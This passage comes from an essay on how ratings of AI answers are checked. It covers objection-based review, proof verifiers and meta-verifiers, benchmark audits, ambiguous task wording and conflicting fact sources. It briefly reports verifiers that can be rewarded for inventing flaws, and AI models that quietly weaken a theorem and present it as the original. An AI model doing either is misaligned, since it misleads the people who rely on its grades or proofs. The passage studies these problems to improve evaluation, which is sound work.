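The two raters who approved Answer B would probably have rejected it if someone had shown them [3, 7, 7]. A vote on the answer counts everyone who overlooked the flaw against the person who found it. Voting on the objection instead avoids this problem because reviewers no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

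Nie, Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge whole research-level proofs and, separately, individual errors claimed in them, 15 times each. A randomly chosen flawed proof drew more rejections than a randomly chosen sound one with a probability of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A serious error drew more confirmations than a minor or invented one with a probability of 0.90. People had determined which proofs were sound, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, determined which errors were serious. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, 0.90 is too high.

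Extra votes also helped more on stated errors than on whole proofs. Going from 10 to 30 votes per stated error raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%, with no false rejections allowed. Going from 16 to 64 votes per whole proof left the share at 35.6%, even with up to 5% false rejections allowed.

All of this assumes that reviewers can follow the objection. Suppose a correct demonstration is so subtle that each reviewer has only a 30% chance of seeing that it is right. A majority of five independent reviewers will then confirm it only 16% of the time. That is the same as in the earlier example of a vote on the answer itself, so the lone rater is no better off. Trouche and colleagues found that people sometimes fail to recognize correct arguments even about short puzzles.

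McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. They reprint a short encryption program with CriticGPT's comments and note that at least one comment is invented, without saying which. One comment is that the program loads its encryption library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library. Another is that the program ignores a tag that would reveal tampering. A reviewer who doesn't know these libraries may find both equally believable. It would help to let reviewers answer "I can't tell" and to send those cases to an expert. Counting that answer as a "no" would throw away the demonstrations that are hardest to follow.

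### Rewarding a verifier for its reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, made this kind of review part of training a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. If the mathematicians had given a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

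1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it kept to the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Training can therefore encourage false demonstrations, as long as they lead to the right label.

To prevent this, mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used the grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that reviews the analysis rather than the proof. Its instructions match most of the conditions for a valid demonstration. It checks whether the proof contains what the analysis attributes to it, whether the alleged defects are real, and whether they justify the score the verifier gave the proof. An analysis gets 0 if all its alleged defects are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are well founded, it gets 1, or 0.5 if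 its wording is inaccurate or the proof's score doesn't fit the defects.

The researchers then multiplied the verifier's original reward by this grade. A verifier that correctly gives a proof a score of 0 earns the full reward only if every flaw it reports is real. It earns half the reward if some are invented, and nothing if all are.

On proofs kept out of training, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is probably real, but the meta-verifier awarded these grades, and training had pushed the verifier to earn high ones. A grade of 0.96 also doesn't mean that 4% of the flaws were invented. The meta-verifier guards against false objections but not missed errors, because its instructions have it find no fault with an analysis that reports no defects, however bad the proof is. An analysis that misses every error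 can therefore still get a high grade.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, provide a more independent test. They trained a verifier with and without a reward for good reasons and compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 94 proofs kept out of training. They then added more training examples. Translated into the terms used here, the results were:

| Training | False rejections | Missed errors |
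|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| With more expert-labeled proofs, mostly flawed | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| With more correct proofs as well | 18.6% | 23.0% |

Rewarding good reasons reduced missed errors a little and barely affected false rejections. With only 94 proofs, even the drop in missed errors could be due to chance. The mix of examples had a much larger effect on false rejections. A verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs rejected too many correct proofs, and adding correct ones to its training more than halved these false rejections.

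### From reviewed objections to labels

Shao and colleagues noticed that reviewing a stated issue was easier than finding one from scratch, and used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyzes the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of these reviews support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
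4. If none of the n analyses identifies a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to a human expert.

Suppose that n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. (These numbers are invented, as Shao and colleagues don't publish theirs.) Five analyses find nothing wrong with a proof, and three give it 0. Reviews support the first of these three by four to one and the second by three to two, but reject the third by four to one. Two analyses are confirmed, so the proof gets 0, although most analyses found nothing wrong. If the reviews had confirmed only one, the case would have been unsettled, and if they had confirmed none, the proof would have got 1.

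With k = 1, this is a single-objection rule with a review step. One confirmed analysis is enough to give the proof a low score, however many others found nothing. A case then stays unsettled only if the reviews reject every analysis that gave the lowest score but confirm a milder complaint.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment when they checked, but they give no figures.

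### What a vote among reviewers can remove

Suppose five reviewers judge a false objection independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. The probability that at least three do so is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%. If each also has an 80% chance of confirming a sound objection, the majority confirms it 94.2% of the time. Voting works well here because each reviewer is usually right.

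Even so, false rejections build up as the number of analyses grows. Suppose each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of inventing a fatal flaw, and each analysis of a certain flawed proof has a 2% chance of finding its one subtle error. With the same five reviewers, and with everyone's mistakes independent, the results are:

| Analyses (n) | Confirmed analyses needed (k) | Correct proofs rejected | Subtle error caught |
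|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 17% | 70% |
| 64 | 2 | 1.5% | 34% |

Requiring two confirmed analyses removes most false rejections, but it halves the chance of catching the subtle error, because often only one analysis finds it. If experts are available, sending them the proofs with a single confirmed objection would avoid some of that loss.

Reviewers share mistakes, just as raters do. Repeated runs of one AI model have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. People may have learned the same rule of thumb, and they all read the same objection, which may be persuasive. Suppose one false objection in ten fools every reviewer, and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of fooling each reviewer independently. Each reviewer then wrongly confirms 20% of false objections. A majority of five confirms 11%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

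The model that Nie, Ye and colleagues used kept confirming a false objection, and it did so in a further test as well. The researchers chose a threshold using one set of correct competition proofs, then tested it on other proofs. Under this threshold, a proof was rejected only if all 16 reviews confirmed the same error. The rule caught 45 of 58 flawed proofs but also rejected two of 50 official solutions. If each review independently had a 20% chance of confirming a false error, all 16 would do so about once in 150 billion attempts. Unless those official solutions were wrong, the reviews were far from independent. Voting on whole proofs did worse, because the same procedure for choosing a threshold left it unable to reject any proofs.

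Reviewers who differ should make fewer shared mistakes. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and a person sorted through the objections. This exposed three false claims, including one that a single confident pass would have missed. The study covered only one problem and one operator, so it shows the arrangement can work but not how often.

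### Other ways to review an objection

Huang and Yang (2025) use reviewed objections to improve answers as well as to judge them. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, a model writes a proof and tries to improve it, and a verifier then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification in a "bug report". An optional step reviews each item and deletes any that isn't a real issue. The model revises the proof using the remaining items, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times. With each of three models, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

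Huang and Yang have not measured how reliable the verifier is. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors. The errors it reports as critical are not always critical, but they almost always call for some revision, and a mathematician wouldn't count some of the gaps it reports as gaps. A mistaken objection does less harm in this pipeline than in labeling, because the model can respond by explaining a step more clearly, which may even improve the proof. When a false objection decides a label, a correct answer stays marked wrong.

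Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, requires more before a flaw reaches review. An AI agent tries to spell out each step of a proof in detail. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem. It must then recheck the alleged flaw and withdraw it if it is just a quibble about wording or an unstated convention.

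The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs in a set of 21, while a model that judged each proof as a whole rejected eight. But the agent also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs because it lacked conventions that specialists take for granted. One proof relied on a property that specialists assume all groups of a certain kind have. The agent rejects a proof if it can't complete every step, even if it has found no flaw. That may suit a system that must never accept a bad proof, but under a single-objection rule, failing to verify a step shouldn't count as demonstrating an error in it.

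### How often reviewers are wrong

*AdvancedMathBench* has one of the more detailed systems for scoring invented flaws. It contains 888 AI-written proofs, and human experts have noted where and why each invalid one fails. The model being tested judges each proof and explains its verdict. Another model compares the explanation with the experts' notes. An objection counts as invented if it concerns a step that the experts didn't mark, gives a substantially different reason, or has no basis in the text of the proof. The scoring is somewhat lenient about objections to steps after the fatal error.

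For a flawed proof, an explanation scores 1 if it identifies every relevant error and adds no important false objections. It scores 0.75 if it identifies the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false objections. It scores 0.5 if it rejects the proof for largely wrong reasons, and 0 if it accepts the proof. The meta-verifier used by Shao and colleagues is stricter, since it gives no credit to an analysis whose objections are all invented, even if the verdict is right.

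When Kong and colleagues graded reasons as well as verdicts, the average score on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3 to 55.1. Part of the drop came from real errors the models overlooked, not just from flaws they invented. But an entirely wrong explanation still keeps half its credit.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it penalized something too harshly, such as a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. A reviewer who checks only whether the omission exists, and not whether it matters, would confirm many of these objections.

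The best reported accuracy figures come from reviewers that had been given the right answer. The reviewing model in *AdvancedMathBench* agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time when it had the experts' notes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), AI models reviewed claims with known flaws, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a description of each flaw, judged whether they had found it. One of the researchers independently checked 100 of these reviews. Sonnet dismissed five (11%) of the 44 that the researcher considered correct. It accepted none of the 56 that the researcher considered wrong, though some of those may have raised a different but real problem. All 100 reviews contained some criticism, so an objection alone is weak evidence that a model has found a real flaw.

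A reviewer in a real rating scheme has no such description. For AI reviewers without one, the best guide here is the result from Nie, Ye and colleagues, whose method rejected two of 50 correct proofs. But that figure measures the whole method, including the search for errors, rather than the reviewer's accuracy on each objection.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes one of the closest tests, in which people looked for faults in deliberately misleading answers, some of them with the help of AI-written critiques (the paper's term for stated faults). The people who had written the misleading answers then judged whether the critiques were valid. They accepted 71% from people who had AI help and 73% from people who didn't, so they considered more than a quarter invalid in both groups. AI help did raise the share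 of cases in which people found the intended flaw from 27% to 45%. These figures don't show how many false critiques people saw and correctly rejected, so they don't give a reviewer's error rate.

When Riley and colleagues planted fake error marks in translations, reviewers accepted about 13% or 25% of them, depending on the language pair. The 20% in the calculation above is therefore realistic for marks that come without an argument. A few careless reviewers were responsible for much of the false acceptance, and a majority vote usually overrules a single careless reviewer.

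McAleese and colleagues tried a harder task. Contractors saw two programs for a difficult contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with AI critiques of both. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run any code. The critiques didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic had missed the real bugs. If so, the contractors had no sound demonstration to recognize. In the main study, contractors typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, which is a good reason not to let raters review their own demonstrations.

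Experts can confirm flaws that earlier readers missed. Nie, Ye and colleagues ran their method with more capable models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed mistakes in every one, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In a paper on another long-standing conjecture, the method found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. But the researchers don't say how many of the reported mistakes the experts rejected, or whether anyone tested the experts with false ones.

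## What if the rater misread the task, or the task is unclear?

A reviewer can confirm that Answer A returns 3 for the list [3, 7, 7] and still not know whether 3 is a mistake. That depends on how the task is worded, and small changes can turn the same objection into different problems.

### One objection, three versions of a task

Suppose a rater objects that Answer A should have returned 7. The original task is to return the second-largest distinct value, so the rater has overlooked "distinct", and the label should stay. The reviewer only has to point to the word. The requirement is in the task even if many raters overlook it, though the author might print the word in bold for the next batch.

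Suppose the task had asked for "the second-largest value". In [3, 7, 7], that is 3 if you rank the different values and 7 if you rank the entries. Answer A fits one reading and Answer B the other, so an objection to either shows only which reading the rater prefers. The author presumably wanted one result and didn't make clear which, unlike in the task of finding two numbers that add up to 10, where the author accepts any correct pair. Marking A wrong could be a false rejection, and marking it correct could be a missed error, so it is better to withhold the label until the author has explained which reading they meant.

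Finally, suppose the task asks for the second-largest distinct value but includes a worked example in which [3, 7, 7] gives 7. Answer A contradicts the example, while Answer B matches it but doesn't follow the written instruction. No program can satisfy both, so a rater can find a counterexample to any answer, and every answer fails under the single-objection rule. The task needs to be fixed, and until it is, every "correct" label recorded for it is suspect, even if nobody has objected.

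Faulty wording doesn't excuse everything. A program that crashes on [4, 1, 9] is wrong however the author meant to treat duplicates.

Contradictions like this do occur in published benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks from that benchmark, with analysis by Claude. One task involved an operator called IsNotOneOf, which should be true when a value is missing from a list. The benchmark's test required "false" for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. The developers had originally built the operator incorrectly and later fixed it, but the benchmark's tests came from before the fix, so a correct program would fail them.

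A rater shouldn't be able to suspend a label merely by calling the task unclear. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, 38% of tasks were called unclear by at least one developer. A claim of ambiguity can meet the same standard as any other objection if the rater states two readings, points to the words that allow each, and gives an input for which they require different results. For example, if a task asks for "the second-largest value" in the list [3, 7, 7], the answer is 7 if duplicates count separately and 3 if they don't.

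### Should an answer have to follow the most natural reading?

There is a reasonable case for holding an answer to the most natural reading of the task, because real requests are rarely complete and people expect a competent assistant to work out what they meant. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* argues that benchmarks that remove ambiguous tasks don't reflect how developers work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* goes further. Its instructions read like everyday messages, and its tests can check important codebase practices that the instructions never mention, because a senior engineer would follow them without being told.

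Accepting every possible reading would also invite abuse. While developing a system that writes mathematical proofs, An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) saw AI models change a quantifier, strengthen an assumption or prove only a special case, then present the result as the original theorem.

These are good reasons to reject far-fetched readings, but not to enforce one of several reasonable ones. Someone who asks an unclear question in conversation can explain what they meant after seeing the answer. A "wrong" label comes with no explanation, and it penalizes a model for a guess a careful person might also have made.

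A rater can fault a model for missing the author's intended reading only if the model could have found out what it was. If every other ranking function in a project ignores duplicates, that convention is part of the specification, and a rater can cite it. A rater can't cite an intention that appears only in the reference solution, because whoever attempts the task doesn't have that solution. Under the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the task is at fault if a test enforces one of several reasonable readings, even if the reference solution makes the intended reading obvious.

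What capable solvers do can also be evidence that a task is unclear. *TestJack* (2026) describes a method for finding faults in programs that had passed a coding benchmark's tests. The method counts a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions don't state it and most models with passing attempts skip it, and it doesn't fail a program over such a requirement. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had at least one ambiguous requirement, although the instructions had been written from scratch and reviewed. In one case, one more sentence and an example would have removed the ambiguity.

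The rule resembles majority voting, which misses errors that nearly everyone makes, but it covers only requirements that the instructions leave out. It wouldn't excuse a program for ignoring "distinct", however many other programs did the same. Agreement among most competent readers is also evidence of what a phrase means, but much weaker evidence that a program works. The method is less convincing when all the readers are AI models, because they may interpret a phrase in the same unusual way.

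### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had to make this kind of judgment hundreds of times in 2026, when it audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs, human experts had already written a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and people had checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

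OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and AI models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from ambiguity that a developer could resolve by reading nearby files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

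In the other campaign, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They had to base their ratings on concrete evidence, and they sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. This campaign found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

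The two reviews classed 200 and 249 of the 286 tasks as broken, so between 163 and 200 tasks must be in both groups. The reviews therefore disagreed about at least 49 tasks, the difference between their totals, and possibly as many as 123.

Much of the gap seems to come from weak tests that let wrong answers pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals are roughly 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents. So the two reviews may have nearly agreed on how many tasks could fail a correct answer because of overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The subtraction is crude, because the engineers often found several faults in one task.

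The engineers agreed less with the agents' review about what was wrong, matching the type of fault it assigned in 74% of cases. The type matters for repair, since adding a missing requirement won't fix a weak test. It also matters for measuring auditors. Aggarwal and Hu cite a benchmark of defects that maintainers had acknowledged, on which counting every flagged task as a success overstated auditors' detection rates by up to 54 percentage points.

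OpenAI interprets the higher human total as a sign that the agents' review was conservative, but the engineers may have had a lower threshold for "broken", so the total doesn't show that they were right about the additional tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the agreement between the reviews isn't evidence about those tasks. OpenAI also doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks as a control, so there is no way to tell how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

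Some informal support comes from a commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

Having reviewers commit to a view before they read the analysis is worth copying, because a confident but mistaken objection can change how they read the task. When the question is whether the task is ambiguous, it would probably be even better if they also read the instructions before the reference solution, because the wording can look clearer than it was once they know the intended answer.

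### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

Sometimes there is no author to ask and no surrounding code to read. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by having people reconsider their own explanations. It used natural language inference, the same kind of task as *Adversarial NLI*, with 500 items from a collection of items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

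Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. Three of the annotators were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was a researcher on the project. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

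In one item, the passage gave the price of a newspaper insert as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators labeled the statement correct, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. Two chose "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted that explanation. The fourth labeled the statement incorrect because the passage mentions cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected the explanation, so the label was an error by the study's definition, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

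Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the three colleagues accepted 82.8%. Of the 878 different labels across all items, 129 were errors. Items kept an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained after a second look.

Agreement between annotators was 0.35 at first, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 after they withdrew their own rejected labels, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels colleagues accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing labels that most people reject leaves the ones they share.

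The researchers also compared ways to predict the errors. Of the 100 labels that colleagues' judgments marked as most doubtful, 47 were errors. The figure was 46 for GPT-4, 42 for a count of the four annotators' original labels, 35 for a count of how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen each label, and about 15 for a random choice. Because counting the annotators' labels also did better than counting the crowd's, most of the colleagues' advantage over the crowd may have come from training rather than from reading people's reasons.

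The main weakness is that the test defines an error as a change of mind. It misses a misreading that the annotator repeats on review, and it counts a sound explanation as an error if the annotator loses confidence in it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions, so they weren't interchangeable. A lasting habit of this kind could be a defensible reading or a persistent mistake, and self-review can't distinguish the two.

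But self-review takes little effort as a first filter for objections. Annotators did not reaffirm about 11% of their explanations on these contentious items. A rater who rereads the task after a break and sees other raters' reasons might withdraw some false objections before they reach a reviewer.

### When one rater would accept either verdict

So far, each rater has had a definite view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which one person considers more than one rating reasonable. Rating forms usually make that person pick one, which is a particular problem for a single-objection rule.

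Suppose every rater considers "correct" a reasonable verdict on some answer, but 30% think "wrong" is reasonable too. If those 30% must pick one of the two verdicts at random, a randomly chosen rater has a 15% chance of recording "wrong". With five independent raters, the chance that at least one records "wrong" is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. An unchecked single-objection rule would then reject the answer more often than not, even though every rater considers "correct" reasonable.

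The recorded verdicts would look the same if 15% of raters firmly believed the answer was wrong and nobody was undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable. They prefer to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every rating they consider reasonable, though this may take more effort.

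The researchers tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with eight AI judges, which resolved such cases very differently. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge who gave a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choices. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable ratings, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions. However, the researchers had only forced choices from people and used a model to infer which other ratings those people would have accepted. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be, but they don't measure how often human raters find more than one rating acceptable.

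A "both are reasonable" option should be separate from "I can't tell". An expert can help when a reviewer can't follow an encryption argument, but can't resolve an ambiguity the author left in the task. Raters who choose "both are reasonable" also concede that they haven't demonstrated an error.

### Recording that the task is at fault

Some systems have a separate verdict for a defective task. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 398 theorems to prove, drawn from recent papers in theoretical computer science. While an AI system searches for a proof, another model criticizes its attempts. If the problem lies in the theorem's wording and not just in the proof, the critic must call it a "specification gap". If no supported reading of the theorem resolves the problem, the critic leaves the case open or sends it to a person. The proof writer must also report a missing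 assumption as a specification gap instead of quietly adding it.

Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the final scoring allows only "pass" or "fail". A proof also fails if it relies on a contradiction between the theorem's assumptions. Such a proof can be formally valid, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but it establishes nothing useful, so rejecting it makes sense. If the assumptions really do conflict, though, the answer fails because of a fault in the task. The researchers reviewed 40 theorems that they hadn't used to develop their method and found all of them faithful and self-contained. Even if those 40 were typical, up to about 7% of the others could still be faulty.

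When a task goes back for repair, whoever found the fault can save its maintainers time by proposing a correction, as the audit process in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) does. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) avoids duplicates by having the auditor report the underlying fault once if one correction would resolve several findings. For example, five objections that come from one unclear word would lead to one repair.

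After a task is corrected, every answer to it needs a new label, not just the disputed one. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that 170 of 1,890 labels (9%) changed when auditors repaired a programming benchmark's descriptions, reference solutions and tests. The repaired tests failed 83 programs that had passed before and passed 87 that had failed. The overall pass rate barely changed, so anyone checking only that rate would have missed the problem.

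### Comparing the objection with the original wording

A simple check covers most of these cases. The rater copies the exact requirement that the answer supposedly violates, and a reviewer compares it with the original task. A rater who has to copy out "the second-largest distinct value" may notice the mistake before submitting the objection. If not, the reviewer has the relevant words at hand. What happens next depends on the comparison:

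- **The rater has dropped or changed a word that matters.** The reviewer rejects the objection, and the label stays.
- **The quotation is accurate, but the wording also allows a reasonable reading that the answer satisfies.** The reviewer withholds the label and asks the author.
- **The quotation is accurate, but another part of the task requires the opposite.** The task goes back for repair.
- **The quotation is accurate and its meaning is clear.** The reviewer goes on to check whether the answer really violates it.

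An and colleagues' system similarly compares the statement a proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, to catch altered theorems. The final scoring in *TCSAlgBench* also requires the AI judge to quote both statements and list any differences. In tests of *QED*, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This result is encouraging, but it reflects all of the system's checks together and doesn't cover proofs the verifier rejected.

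An accurate quotation can still mislead if it omits an exception in the next sentence, so the reviewer should read the whole task and work out the expected result before looking at the rater's. A rater who finds nothing in the task to quote may still have a valid objection, because some requirements come from conventions. The rater can then quote the convention, such as a comment in nearby code, and the reviewer can check that the model that wrote the answer could see it.

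## What if the demonstration rests on a disputed source or a judgement of importance?

A rater who has read the task correctly still has to show what a right answer would be. A reference solution can show this for Answer A and Answer B. Few questions about the world come with one, so the rater usually cites a source. Suppose a rater objects to the earlier answer that gave a town's 2021 population as 48,000, citing a document that gives 45,200.

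### How a cited source can fail

The rater may have misread the document. Perhaps 45,200 is the number of adults, or a forecast from 2015. A reviewer can check by reading the sentences around the figure, which is much quicker if the rater has quoted the passage instead of just naming the document.

The figure might be from the wrong year, as in the earlier example, or it might be for another town with the same name or for the town without its suburbs. The source could also be unreliable, such as a travel website that gives no source for its figure. Finding the same number on ten other websites adds little evidence if they all copied it from the first.

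The hardest case is a conflict between good sources. Suppose the national census counted 45,200 residents in 2021, while the town's register listed 48,000. A census can miss people, and a register can include people who have moved away. A rater who accurately quotes one figure, for the right place and year, hasn't shown that an answer giving the other is false.

Written criteria can settle some conflicts. Under the instructions in *CAAFC* (2026), people compare two pieces of evidence by how well their dates fit the claim, how directly they address it, and whether they include the necessary details. The majority of three people almost always preferred the same evidence as a group of language models. But that comparison used cases on which the models were unanimous, and these were probably easier than most. The criteria also wouldn't help anyone choose between the census and the register, since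 both are direct, complete and from the right year.

### Contradicted by a source, or false?

If the task was to report the census figure, the census proves 48,000 wrong, even if the census takers missed thousands of people. If the task was to find out how many people lived in the town, the census is only evidence, and the register is evidence for the other side. The same passage can therefore justify different labels:

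| What the reviewer finds | Task: report what a given source contains | Task: answer a question about the world |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the answer, and no comparable source supports it | Wrong | Wrong, if the source is reliable |
| The source contradicts the answer, but an equally good one supports it | Wrong | Withhold the label |
| The source doesn't mention the point | Wrong, if the answer attributes it to the source | The objection fails |
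| The passage concerns another date or entity | The objection fails | The objection fails |

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) instructed annotators to check whether AI-written answers were faithful to news articles. One practice claim was that India overtook China as the most populous country in 2021. Articles that gave the year as 2022 would refute it, but articles that gave no year would leave it with insufficient evidence. If two articles conflicted, annotators could use the publication dates to decide between them, but not their opinion of which was more trustworthy. That rule makes sense for checking faithfulness to sources, but someone judging whether the answer is true would have to consider trustworthiness.

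Automatic fact-checkers often combine "refuted" and "no evidence found" into one verdict, "unsupported". Under a single-objection rule, a failed search for evidence would then count as demonstrating an error. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people judged 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic checker. Where the two agreed, their judgements matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

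Harder claims make this worse. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on claims from long research reports written by AI. One of them, SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024), splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each and judges it from the returned snippets. SAFE rejected 59% of the claims that the benchmark labels as supported. Checkers of this type were designed for simpler facts, and they often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. Using the same language model, a checker that Huang and colleagues built to read whole documents rejected only 12% of the supported claims. However, they had also used it to correct the benchmark's labels, which may have given it an advantage.

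A source's silence can occasionally be good evidence that a claim is false. In *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) had annotators check claims against Wikipedia, and give the example "Shakira is Canadian". An article that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer doesn't rule out a second nationality, but it would be strange for it to leave out a Canadian one. The annotators therefore asked themselves whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence. A rater who relies on this kind of inference should explain why the source would have mentioned the fact if it were true.

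### How often people agree about sources

In *FEVEROUS*, pairs of annotators working separately chose the same evidence for only 42% of claims. Their agreement on the verdict was 0.65 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.92 when they had chosen identical evidence. Some of that gap may arise because annotators can more easily find the same evidence for a simple claim. Still, Aly and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from the choice of evidence.

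In a third of the disagreements, one annotator had decided there wasn't enough information, a verdict given to only 5% of claims in the dataset. In the rest, the annotators reached opposite verdicts. Some had miscounted cells in a large table or overlooked one false detail in a long claim. Others never found the relevant page, for instance because its title didn't appear in the claim, and some made careless mistakes.

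A demonstration should prevent many of these disagreements, because it directs the reviewer to the page and the detail. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two people rechecked 50 claims using the passage the first annotator had relied on, and all three agreed on 94% of them. But a reviewer who reads only the cited passage won't discover a better source that contradicts it. The annotators in *VeriTrail* received nine or ten articles per claim, and 13% of the claims required other articles. A reviewer should therefore spend some time looking for evidence that supports the answer before accepting an objection.

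It also helps to ask people whether they are unsure. Agreement among the five annotators in *VeriTrail* was 0.68 on claims where nobody reported doubt and 0.38 where at least one person did. Some disagreements were mistakes, but Metropolitansky and Larson considered others to be reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. These results support letting reviewers answer "I can't tell". That option wouldn't catch reviewers who are confident and wrong, as the specialists tested by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues often were.

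In medicine, the verdict can depend on whether the reviewer relies on published sources or professional knowledge. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 834 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions, nearly all of which earlier annotators or an AI judge had disagreed about. Medical experts and fact-checkers certified by the recruitment platform Prolific then judged whether each passage contained an error. The fact-checkers had to find evidence, while the experts could use their training.

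The medical experts and fact-checkers disagreed on about 27% of the passages. In two-thirds of those cases, only the medical expert saw an error. If either verdict were enough to confirm an error, about 93% of the passages would count as wrong, compared with 66% if both were necessary. Neither group was consistent enough to serve as the final authority. Two medical experts judging the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

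### Changing a label when someone brings better evidence

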